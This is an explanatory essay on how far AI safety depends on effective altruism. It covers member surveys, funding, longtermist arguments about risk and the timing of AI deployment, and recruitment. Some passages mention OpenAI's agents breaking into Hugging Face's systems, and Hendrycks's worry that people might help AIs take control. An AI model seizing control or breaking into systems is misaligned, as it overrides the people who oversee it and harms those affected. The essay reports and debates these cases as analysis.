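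The effective altruists favored work on AI risk less than they thought other effective altruists did. Asked how promising various causes were, they rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, but predicted that the community as a whole would rate AI risk and other existential risks highest. On a scale from one to five, they gave these risks an average of 3.84 and expected others to give them 4.43. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but they thought more than 40% of the community would agree.

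AE Studio suggests that effective altruists judge their community's priorities partly by where its money goes. The largest funder spends heavily on AI, so people assume that everybody else shares its priorities. If this is right, the movement looks more united about AI than it is, even to its own members. Those with doubts may keep quiet because they think few others share them.

But at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The company wanted two separate groups, so it meant the survey of effective altruists for people not involved in technical alignment work. It then asked them to predict the views of the whole community, including people who work on alignment and presumably think it promising. Leaving those people out lowers the actual score but shouldn't change the predictions. AI risk was level with global health in the much larger EA Survey, which had no such exclusion. Respondents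 may therefore have understood their community better than the company concluded. Rating a cause as promising also differs slightly from deciding how much money it should get.

Alignment researchers also misjudged one another's views. They accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues favoured, but they were wrong about their colleagues' timelines and wrongly expected them to see safety work as incompatible with making AI more capable. So it would be unwise to rely on members' claims about what "everyone" in either group believes.

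### How many people in AI safety are effective altruists

None of this shows how many AI safety researchers belong to effective altruism. The EA Survey reaches people already in touch with the movement, and even if all of them cared about AI, most people working on AI safety might still have nothing to do with effective altruism. AE Studio deliberately kept its two groups apart, so its results can't show how much they overlap.

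AE Studio also found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. An engineer who had moved from ordinary machine learning to a safety team and read neither site would probably never have seen the survey. Some respondents didn't name their employers. Those who did included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none at Google DeepMind, which has long had safety researchers. Readers suspected that the alignment respondents were unusually junior. Only about 40% of them had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they were helping to lead an alignment organisation.

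Such a sample disproportionately misses people who keep their distance from effective altruism or reject the name, so it tends to make AI safety look closer to the movement than it is. AE Studio might have found larger differences in politics and moral outlook if it had also reached researchers who never visit either website.

A better approach would be to ask everyone who passes through the field's main training programmes. No good survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The obvious candidate is MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. MATS (2026) analysed what became of its alumni, using 123 responses to a survey from the third quarter of 2025. The survey covered their jobs, funding and publications, and what they thought the programme had done for them, but it does not appear to have asked whether they considered themselves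 effective altruists. Replying was also voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

MATS collects information on what its applicants believe. The roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 each ranked risks from AI by importance, and staff scored how closely each ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that the fifth of applicants who agreed most closely with the reference had a 15% chance of getting onto a mentor's list of preferred candidates, compared with 4% for the fifth who agreed least.

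Previous involvement in AI safety made almost no difference to whether applicants got onto the MATS mentors' lists. If one listed applicant and one who missed out were picked at random, the listed applicant would have been involved in more courses, programmes and organisations about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS thinks this is because the number of such activities is a poor measure of how serious they were. The programme doesn't seem to favour people just for having been involved, but it does favour those who agree with it about which dangers matter most. Many effective altruists presumably agree, but a security engineer who has never been to an EA meeting might too.

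Even a survey question about identity would miss the "EA-adjacent" and others who avoid the label. Some people who give to the movement's charities, or chose their careers on its advice, don't call themselves effective altruists because to them it sounds like calling themselves good people. It would be better to ask separately, for example, whether someone has attended an EA conference, taken career advice from 80,000 Hours, or held a job or grant that an EA donor paid for. The answers would probably give quite different figures for the overlap, and readers could decide which one mattered.

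There is no agreed count of the field's workers either. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives one estimate, but estimates vary a good deal with the method. Someone who counts only researchers at non-profits will find a field much closer to effective altruism than someone who also includes safety teams at AI companies, government testers and university departments.

Ties between organisations are easier to document. 80,000 Hours now advises people on how to become AI safety grantmakers. Its *Grantmaking for AI safety* discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the writer. Someone could therefore learn about AI safety from one organisation, take a job funded by another, and later help that funder choose whom to support, all within a fairly small circle. The number of people who have followed this path is unknown.

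### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. (Field-building is deliberate work to bring people and money into AI safety.) It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. By comparison, Campos and Schiff put all its AI grants up to 2023 at $330 million.

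Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Decisions have also become faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, wants to bring other leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

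Coefficient still supports the movement's older causes. It also raised its 2026 commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. It described the increase as a one-off surge in a statement quoted in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It is therefore spending about as much on global health as on AI safety this year, similar to the even split that respondents to the EA Survey wanted.

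The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. A dozen evaluators advise Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on where to give his money. In 2025 they recommended grants totaling $34.3 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Nearly $10 million of that was conditional on recipients finding other donors to match it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classifies the recipients based on their websites, estimates that about 86% of the total was for AI and 7% for biosecurity. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

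Tallinn's grants show how loosely the phrase "EA money" fits some of these donors, and receiving a grant evidently doesn't make someone an effective altruist. The Centre for Effective Altruism was listed for only $117,000 in 2025. Two organizations in the rationalist community, MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, were listed for $1.6 million and $1.3 million. The list also included $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell that works on responsible AI.

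However, the donors and recipients overlap. Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the evaluators, who worked in three panels. Nearly all of MIRI's money came on the recommendation of a panel he didn't sit on, so his role isn't evidence that he favoured his own institute, but it does show how few people have the relevant knowledge.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives the most useful overview of donors to the field. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are often best guesses, and the shares in the last column are calculated from them.

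| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Smaller funders | 19 | 30 | 2% |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026, even though its own giving would more than double. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's share would fall from about 6% to 2%. Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, would be the second-largest source. The same list shows about 110 full-time staff working on AI safety grants across all these funders, 70 of them at Coefficient. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can apply elsewhere, but the other funders have far fewer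 people to read her proposal.

These percentages are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another, which passes it on. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than the $351 million Coefficient reports, perhaps because the two figures cover different kinds of grant. The bulletin also doubled Longview's figure for the first half of 2026 to estimate the full year.

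Earlier estimates were even less reliable. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024 at $63.6 million, well under half of what the organisation now says it committed that year. The same overview cites older estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. These figures are too unreliable to give an exact growth rate, but the field's annual funding has clearly grown from a few million dollars to well over a billion in about a decade.

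### Money from outside effective altruism

In 2025 Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, was the only large donor on the bulletin's list with clear roots outside effective altruism and neighbouring communities. It supplied less than 2% of the total. Counting the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, would bring the outside share for 2026 to about 15%. That figure may be too high, because the foundation's $250 million is for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

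But a list of charitable donors leaves out much of the money least connected to effective altruism. AI companies pay their own safety teams, governments fund institutes that test models, and universities pay professors' salaries. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a rough total of $189 million, including $30 million from AI companies and $5 million from the US National Science Foundation, but doesn't account for uncertainty. There is no good recent figure for the companies. They employ many safety researchers at high salaries, so Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety must be smaller than its share of donations, possibly much smaller.

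AI companies also make some grants to outsiders. Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes models for others to download and modify, offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, supports an AI Safety Fund. That fund, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all helped fund FAR.AI, a research non-profit with more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). It is hard to tell from the funding of an organisation like this whether it belongs to the movement.

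Coefficient Giving would like recipients to have a wider range of donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Policy groups especially need a range of donors, because in politics it matters who provides the money. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that might do valuable work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Another donor could support them.

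Much of the new money is likely to come from people who got rich from AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and only part of it would go to AI safety. Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

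These donations may make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on AI companies. Stan points to Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient pays for much of Redwood's work, and if future donations depend on the share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, the budget for scrutinizing those companies will too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot of their wealth in AI. If so, the older donors offer less protection against a crash than they seem to. One commenter on his questions thought this might matter little, because AI safety would need less money if AI stalled.

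It will also become harder to tell how much of the money comes from effective altruists. Anthropic's staff hold the same shares whether or not they have ties to the movement. A donor may choose her causes by the movement's reasoning and give through Longview without ever calling herself an effective altruist. Future lists of funders will probably show her money under Longview either way.

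## Whether worry about AI depends on effective altruist ethics

People can worry about AI without sharing effective altruists' ethics. Someone who thinks AI may well kill her family within twenty years has enough reason to want it stopped, whatever she believes about charity or distant generations. But her ethics affects how much she should give up to remove a very small risk, and how long she should wait for safer AI if AI might cure the diseases she would otherwise die of.

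### The longtermist argument

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave an early and influential version of the longtermist argument. It estimates how many potential lives are lost while the stars' energy goes unused. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If a life lasts a century, each century's delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. For readers who doubted that simulated people were possible, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and found that every second of delay still lost more than ten trillion potential lives.

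Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, even developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible total, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of ten million years.

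The argument assumes that good lives add up, so that a trillion of them are far better than a billion, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today. Bostrom thought weaker versions of both assumptions would be enough. But someone can reject the conclusion by taking a person-affecting view, which holds that it harms nobody if a happy person never comes to exist. On that view, he wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else.

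### An argument that needs no future people

In April 2022, Alexander complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that effective altruists were making their case harder than necessary, often by first asking people to care as much about their descendants in the year 30,000 as about themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If AI might kill everyone when it arrives, then anyone under about 50 might die of it, along with everyone they know. A person only has to believe the forecast and want to live to be worried by this. Many forecasters have since moved their dates closer, which strengthens the argument.

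Alexander also thought that longtermists would rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful people who cared only about the next century. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between a guarantee of lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and only someone who also counts future generations has a clear reason to choose the chance of preventing the war. He admitted that he had rigged the example, since nobody can guarantee lifting a billion people out of poverty.

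An EA Forum post from August 2022, *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*, argued that a movement named after altruism filters out two kinds of people. Some fear extinction for ordinary reasons and don't want to have to rethink their morals before they can help. Others want to help the poor and leave when they find everyone discussing AI. The post gives no figures for either group. Its author, who had helped to found an effective altruism group at Microsoft, shared the longtermists' fears but admitted to worrying mainly about harm to self and loved ones.

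One commenter replied that fear for oneself is a poor reason to work on AI safety. If there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, the whole field can cut that chance by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work, then her career has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. To an altruist, that is worth about 7,000 lives, but a little exercise would probably reduce her own chance of dying by as much.

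The post's author accepted this but answered that a cause also needs public support. Voters who are afraid of pandemics will want their government to test wastewater for new germs, whether or not they care about trillions of unborn people. Self-interest is therefore a better reason to vote for AI regulation than to spend a career on AI safety. Such a career takes some altruism, but not necessarily concern for unborn people, because the 7,000 lives in the commenter's calculation all belong to people already alive.

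MacAskill had a different objection to dropping longtermism. Replying to Alexander, he argued that campaigners should promote what they fundamentally care about, because people who accept only a convenient substitute may later act against the campaigners' aims. For example, people who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which animal advocates don't want. Similarly, someone who worries about AI only for the sake of people alive today may decide that the risk is small compared with what AI could do for them, and become an accelerationist. That person may also see little reason to prevent a future in which people keep control of AI but use it to make bad values permanent. MacAskill thought that a large share of the future's expected value could be lost that way.

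### When future people change the answer

Longtermism does not always affect where a donor should give. Suppose she can spend $1 billion on a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 of them in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the malaria nets it directed money to in 2022–2024. The programme is more than four times as cost-effective as the nets, so she should choose it even if she counts only people alive today.

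Suppose the same $1 billion lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million. It then saves 800 people in expectation, at $1.25 million each. That is about 230 times what it costs to save a life with nets, so a donor who counts only people now alive should buy nets.

A government might still pay for the programme. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which is the benefit it counts for each expected death that a safety measure prevents. The table shows the two invented cases and the points at which the programme's cost per life equals each benchmark.

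| Cut in extinction risk for $1 billion | Present lives saved in expectation | Cost per life | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | Cheaper than malaria nets |
| 1 in 44,000 | 182,000 | $5,500 | Same as malaria nets |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1.25 million | Dearer than nets, below the US government value |
| 1 in 114 million | 70 | $14.2 million | Same as the US government value |

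The US government normally uses its figure to protect Americans, who are only about 340 million of the world's 8 billion people. If it counted only them, the 1-in-10-million programme would save 34 people at about $29 million each, which is too expensive. The programme would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 5 million to be worth the money. An ordinary government could therefore justify spending a good deal on very small reductions in extinction risk for its own citizens' sake, without appealing to effective altruism or longtermism.

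Longtermism changes the donor's answer when a programme would cut the risk of extinction by less than about 1 in 44,000, and it can do so with far fewer future lives than Bostrom's 10³⁸. For the 1-in-10-million programme to match malaria nets, extinction would have to involve losing about 1.8 trillion lives, counting both the people it kills and those it prevents from being born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in roughly 14,000 years, and modern humans have already existed for far longer. A donor who gives each future life a tenth of the weight of a present one would need about 140,000 years of births, which is still far fewer lives than Bostrom's figure.

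Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic. GiveWell has many high-quality studies of nets, but no study can measure how much a research grant lowers the chance of extinction. Alexander doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million to lower the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million, both because nobody can reliably calculate such numbers and because $30 million should achieve much more. The forecaster Eli Lifland, cited in the August 2022 post, roughly estimated that work on existential risk was about as cost-effective as global health even without counting future people. If that is right, a donor who counts only the living could reasonably choose either cause. A longtermist could be much less sure than that donor that a project will work and still prefer it to nets.

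Counting every death equally also favours AI safety somewhat, because malaria nets mostly save young children, who have more years left to live than the average person. Counting years of life instead would change the second row of the table a little, but the change would be small next to a 230-fold gap.

### How long to wait for safer AI

The two ways of counting differ far more on delay, because advanced AI might also save lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI would either kill everyone or immediately end all these deaths. Someone who counts only present people should then accept a year's delay only if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.38 points.

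A longtermist would accept the same delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. By Bostrom's 2003 figure, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

A ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points to benefit present people in this example. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% can't support the pause on their behalf, even if it would make AI perfectly safe, but someone who thinks it is 50% and expects ten more years of research to reduce it to 40% can. So people like Yudkowsky, who consider extinction nearly certain, don't need longtermism to want a long halt. People with low estimates who want one probably need either longtermism or a moral objection to gambling with other people's lives.

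Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through this trade-off and surprised many readers of his earlier work. He considered only existing people and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

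Few people want to give up advanced AI forever, so Bostrom next asked how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his simplest model, it follows from his equations that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. He set m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives about 19%. People who start with a 50% risk should wait a little over nine years, those who start at 20% should wait about eight months, and those at 10% shouldn't wait at all. A longtermist would think it reckless to launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone when another year's wait could lower it to 17%.

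The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's 2.5% is more than three times the actual share of people who die each year, about 0.75%. He chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life, but the real rate starts lower and rises as today's population ages. With a rate of 0.75%, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%. His simplest model therefore probably exaggerates the harm of waiting during the first few years.

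Bostrom's more complex models allow for impatience, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and people's reluctance to risk the years they can already expect to live. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, since researchers would learn most from testing the real system. He also described many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent. He added that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

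An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also found that self-interest favours taking risks. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who valued only their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Both models give some support to MacAskill's worry that people who don't count future generations may become accelerationists.

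Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. He pointed out that Bostrom had reached a new conclusion by leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about, and not by lowering his estimate of the danger. Häggström also doubted that ordinary people want what the model assumes. He didn't expect them to accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. And he thought nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom never mentioned.

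In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more complex view and so worth examining separately. This answers the complaint about future generations fairly well, but not the one about consent. A surgeon has to let a patient refuse a risky operation, even if it would lengthen her life on average. Someone can object to AI companies over consent without accepting longtermism or thinking the risk is high.

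### Whether utilitarians would let AI replace humanity

In all these calculations, longtermists are the most cautious, but only if they think the future would lose its value without humans. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that many influential people at AI companies don't believe it would. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, so he takes the danger from AI seriously.

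Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing, whichever species enjoys it. If AIs can feel, and can get more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a total utilitarian should apparently give everything to the AIs, even if humans die out. Philosophers have long made this kind of objection using an imaginary "utility monster", which turns resources into pleasure better than anyone else. Hendrycks thinks AIs could become real utility monsters.

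Hendrycks finds signs of this thinking in the work of longtermists. He says people at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If happy AIs replaced humanity, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly an existential catastrophe in the wider sense. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk does refer to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and his larger estimate of future lives is of simulated people.

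Hendrycks also cites "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He compares the humans' share to a terrarium. How bad it would be depends on the total resources. In the supercluster from Bostrom's earlier paper, 0.01% would still be about a billion stars, but 0.01% of the Earth would be a very small reserve.

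Hendrycks worries about what these people might do if they had to choose between human survival and an enormous amount of AI wellbeing, though he doesn't claim that they want humans to die. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of society, a utilitarian at an AI company might think this would deprive trillions of AIs of good lives, and might help AIs take control even with no guarantee that humans would survive. He quotes Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher who has argued that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover, though Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

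There is little evidence about how common such views are. Hendrycks relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, who helped popularise the term "existential safety". Critch thinks that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept humanity dying out because they expect AIs to be morally better than humans, and that another one in twenty would accept it because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they concern the whole profession, not effective altruists. Hendrycks also lists people at Anthropic with past or family ties to the movement, but we can't infer from those ties what they would do with humanity's future.

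Some effective altruists answered him in the EA Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter observed that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in control, because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing, may suffer, or may fail to create a flourishing future.

Another reply was that even someone who wants happy AIs to inherit the universe has to solve alignment first. An AI that escapes human control will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is no particular reason to expect those goals to include anyone's happiness, even its own. Somebody objected that an AI whose goal was its own wellbeing might achieve it very well while killing everyone else. That is possible, but anyone counting on it would be taking an enormous risk with the wellbeing a utilitarian cares about. The alignment reply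 seems the best answer to Hendrycks for today's AI, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliably good goals or how to tell whether it is happy.

This reply is weaker about the long run. If researchers learned to build reliably happy AIs, a strict total utilitarian would have to agree that replacing humans could be right. Many effective altruists aren't strict total utilitarians. But the EA Survey found a link between rating AI highly and expecting much of the future's value to lie in digital minds. This suggests that some effective altruists take the idea Hendrycks describes seriously, though it doesn't mean they accept human extinction.

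The commenters also disputed Hendrycks's reasoning about ethics. One complained that he rejected impartiality because it led to a conclusion he disliked, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Hendrycks prefers "Eigenism", the theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A critic asked whether this would justify sexism or racism, since people often feel closer to their own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but the same critic says the paper that sets out the theory gives the family dog about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

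Longtermists can avoid Hendrycks's conclusion without adopting his theory. Bostrom's smaller estimate of future lives counts only biological humans, and it still supports giving the same priority to preventing extinction. A longtermist who cares only about human descendants has strong reason to delay dangerous AI, though one who came to believe that AIs would be happier successors would lose most of that reason.

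## How people are recruited, and what the name does to who joins

Many people who fear AI never do anything about it, often because they don't know where to start. Effective altruists have worked on this problem for years, and the clubs, courses and fellowships they started or paid for now reach thousands of people a year. Most of these programmes don't have "effective altruism" in their names, though a student may well come across the name at the beginning.

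### From a student club to a paid job

Some recruits start in a student club. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* describes the revival of the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, which had emptied by 2024 because its organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. Its new president, Hazem Hassan, opened the first meeting by talking about charity. He said that in 2013 it cost about $40,000 to train a guide dog for one blind American, and under $20 to pay for surgery in Africa for trachoma, which causes blindness. Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur and give his money away. Then he read a study in which even the sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%, and he began to consider a career in AI safety.

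Some students met these ideas even earlier. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants and offered them scholarships of up to $50,000. It also hosted them for twelve days in Berkeley, where alignment researchers came to talk about their work. Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for it. One of the teenagers now does AI safety research at Penn. Another also attended a similar programme called Non-Trivial. He said its worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology", though he later helped run it and now works on alignment.

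Other people start by reading. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, recalled in Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that most of the people she saw drawn in had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with a few from philosophy and physics. They read blogs and then, often, the same few books: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. MacAskill and Ord are effective altruists, so someone who never attends a club may still learn about AI risk from the movement.

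The usual next step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, the largest provider whose numbers are easy to find, grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and is now based in San Francisco. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and gives a figure of more than 10,000 for 2026. Some of these people study biosecurity instead of AI. The courses are free, and the technical one takes about 30 hours.

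Most people who take these courses can't be going on to work in the field. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. And some of those who do go on would have done so anyway. Before one alignment course in 2022, 5% of the participants were working on AI safety, and afterwards 37% were, an increase of 105 people. By one estimate, only about 20 of the 105 made the move because of the course. The rest were already interested, and the course sped up their move. On those numbers, a programme that took credit for every graduate who found a job in the field would exaggerate its influence about fivefold.

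A recruit who has finished a course may want career advice, and 80,000 Hours has long been the obvious place to get it. In March 2025 it shifted its focus towards AGI. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, explained that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were large, and that few people were working to reduce them. 80,000 Hours would therefore put its new effort into helping people work on AGI, but keep its older material on other subjects online. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a young newcomer to the movement, put the AGI share of new podcasts and articles at about 80%. The newcomer thought the decision might well be right but was uneasy that others had so little say or warning.

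Before the change, a student who asked 80,000 Hours how to do good with her career might have ended up working in global health, farmed animal welfare, AI or government. She can still read its old pages on all of these, but new material, and whatever the staff are excited about, is now likely to be about AI. So 80,000 Hours now recruits more directly for AI safety, and effective altruists who care most about other causes get less help from it than they used to.

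The next step is a fellowship, where places are much scarcer. MATS had roughly eighteen applicants for each place in summer 2026. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Some people from its programmes that year went on to Google DeepMind and the US Senate. ML4Good runs shorter programmes, which are free eight-day residential bootcamps with one track for technical work and another for policy and strategy. Its alumni held a reunion at EA Global's 2026 London conference, so a recruit who joined through a bootcamp without effective altruism in its name might still meet her old classmates at an effective altruism event.

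A recruit then needs a salary. She may get a job at one of the organisations that Coefficient Giving and other large donors support, or a grant while she looks for one. BlueDot Impact offers between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. It will also pay up to $20,000 at short notice for someone to try an idea.

"Effective altruism" is therefore mostly a name for the early and social parts of this path: the student clubs, the Centre for Effective Altruism that supports them, the EA Forum and the conferences. BlueDot, MATS, GovAI, ML4Good and the biggest funder don't use it, and 80,000 Hours never had it in its name.

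Recruits can skip the early parts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists open problems and appeals to their professional values. It says that mathematicians care about truth, but that a "civic mathematician" also asks what the truths are for. It sends readers to the mentoring programmes MATS and SPAR for a first project, and to funders including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A mathematician who takes up the invitation may end up in the same fellowship as Hassan, paid by the same donors, without having heard about guide dogs and trachoma.

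PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, finds members through street protests and a public Discord server, an online chat space that anyone can join. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch, gave a speech at a protest called Stop the AI Race. Newcomers don't need to win a place or know any machine learning. The drawback is that organisers know very little about who has joined. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that a man linked to a violent attack had posted 34 messages on the server over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Organisers of a selective fellowship are much less likely to be surprised in this way, but they also turn nearly everyone away, including many who would make good protesters.

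### What Ahmed and colleagues found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) asked how these parts fit together. Their study is an ethnography, so they tried to describe the community's customs and shared beliefs rather than measure how many people held them. They began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and the kinds of people and projects it funded. They then analysed online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

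One study concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its recruitment and its research help sustain each other. The study opens with an imagined computing student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads papers posted on the forums. Eventually she notices that the community behind most of her big decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

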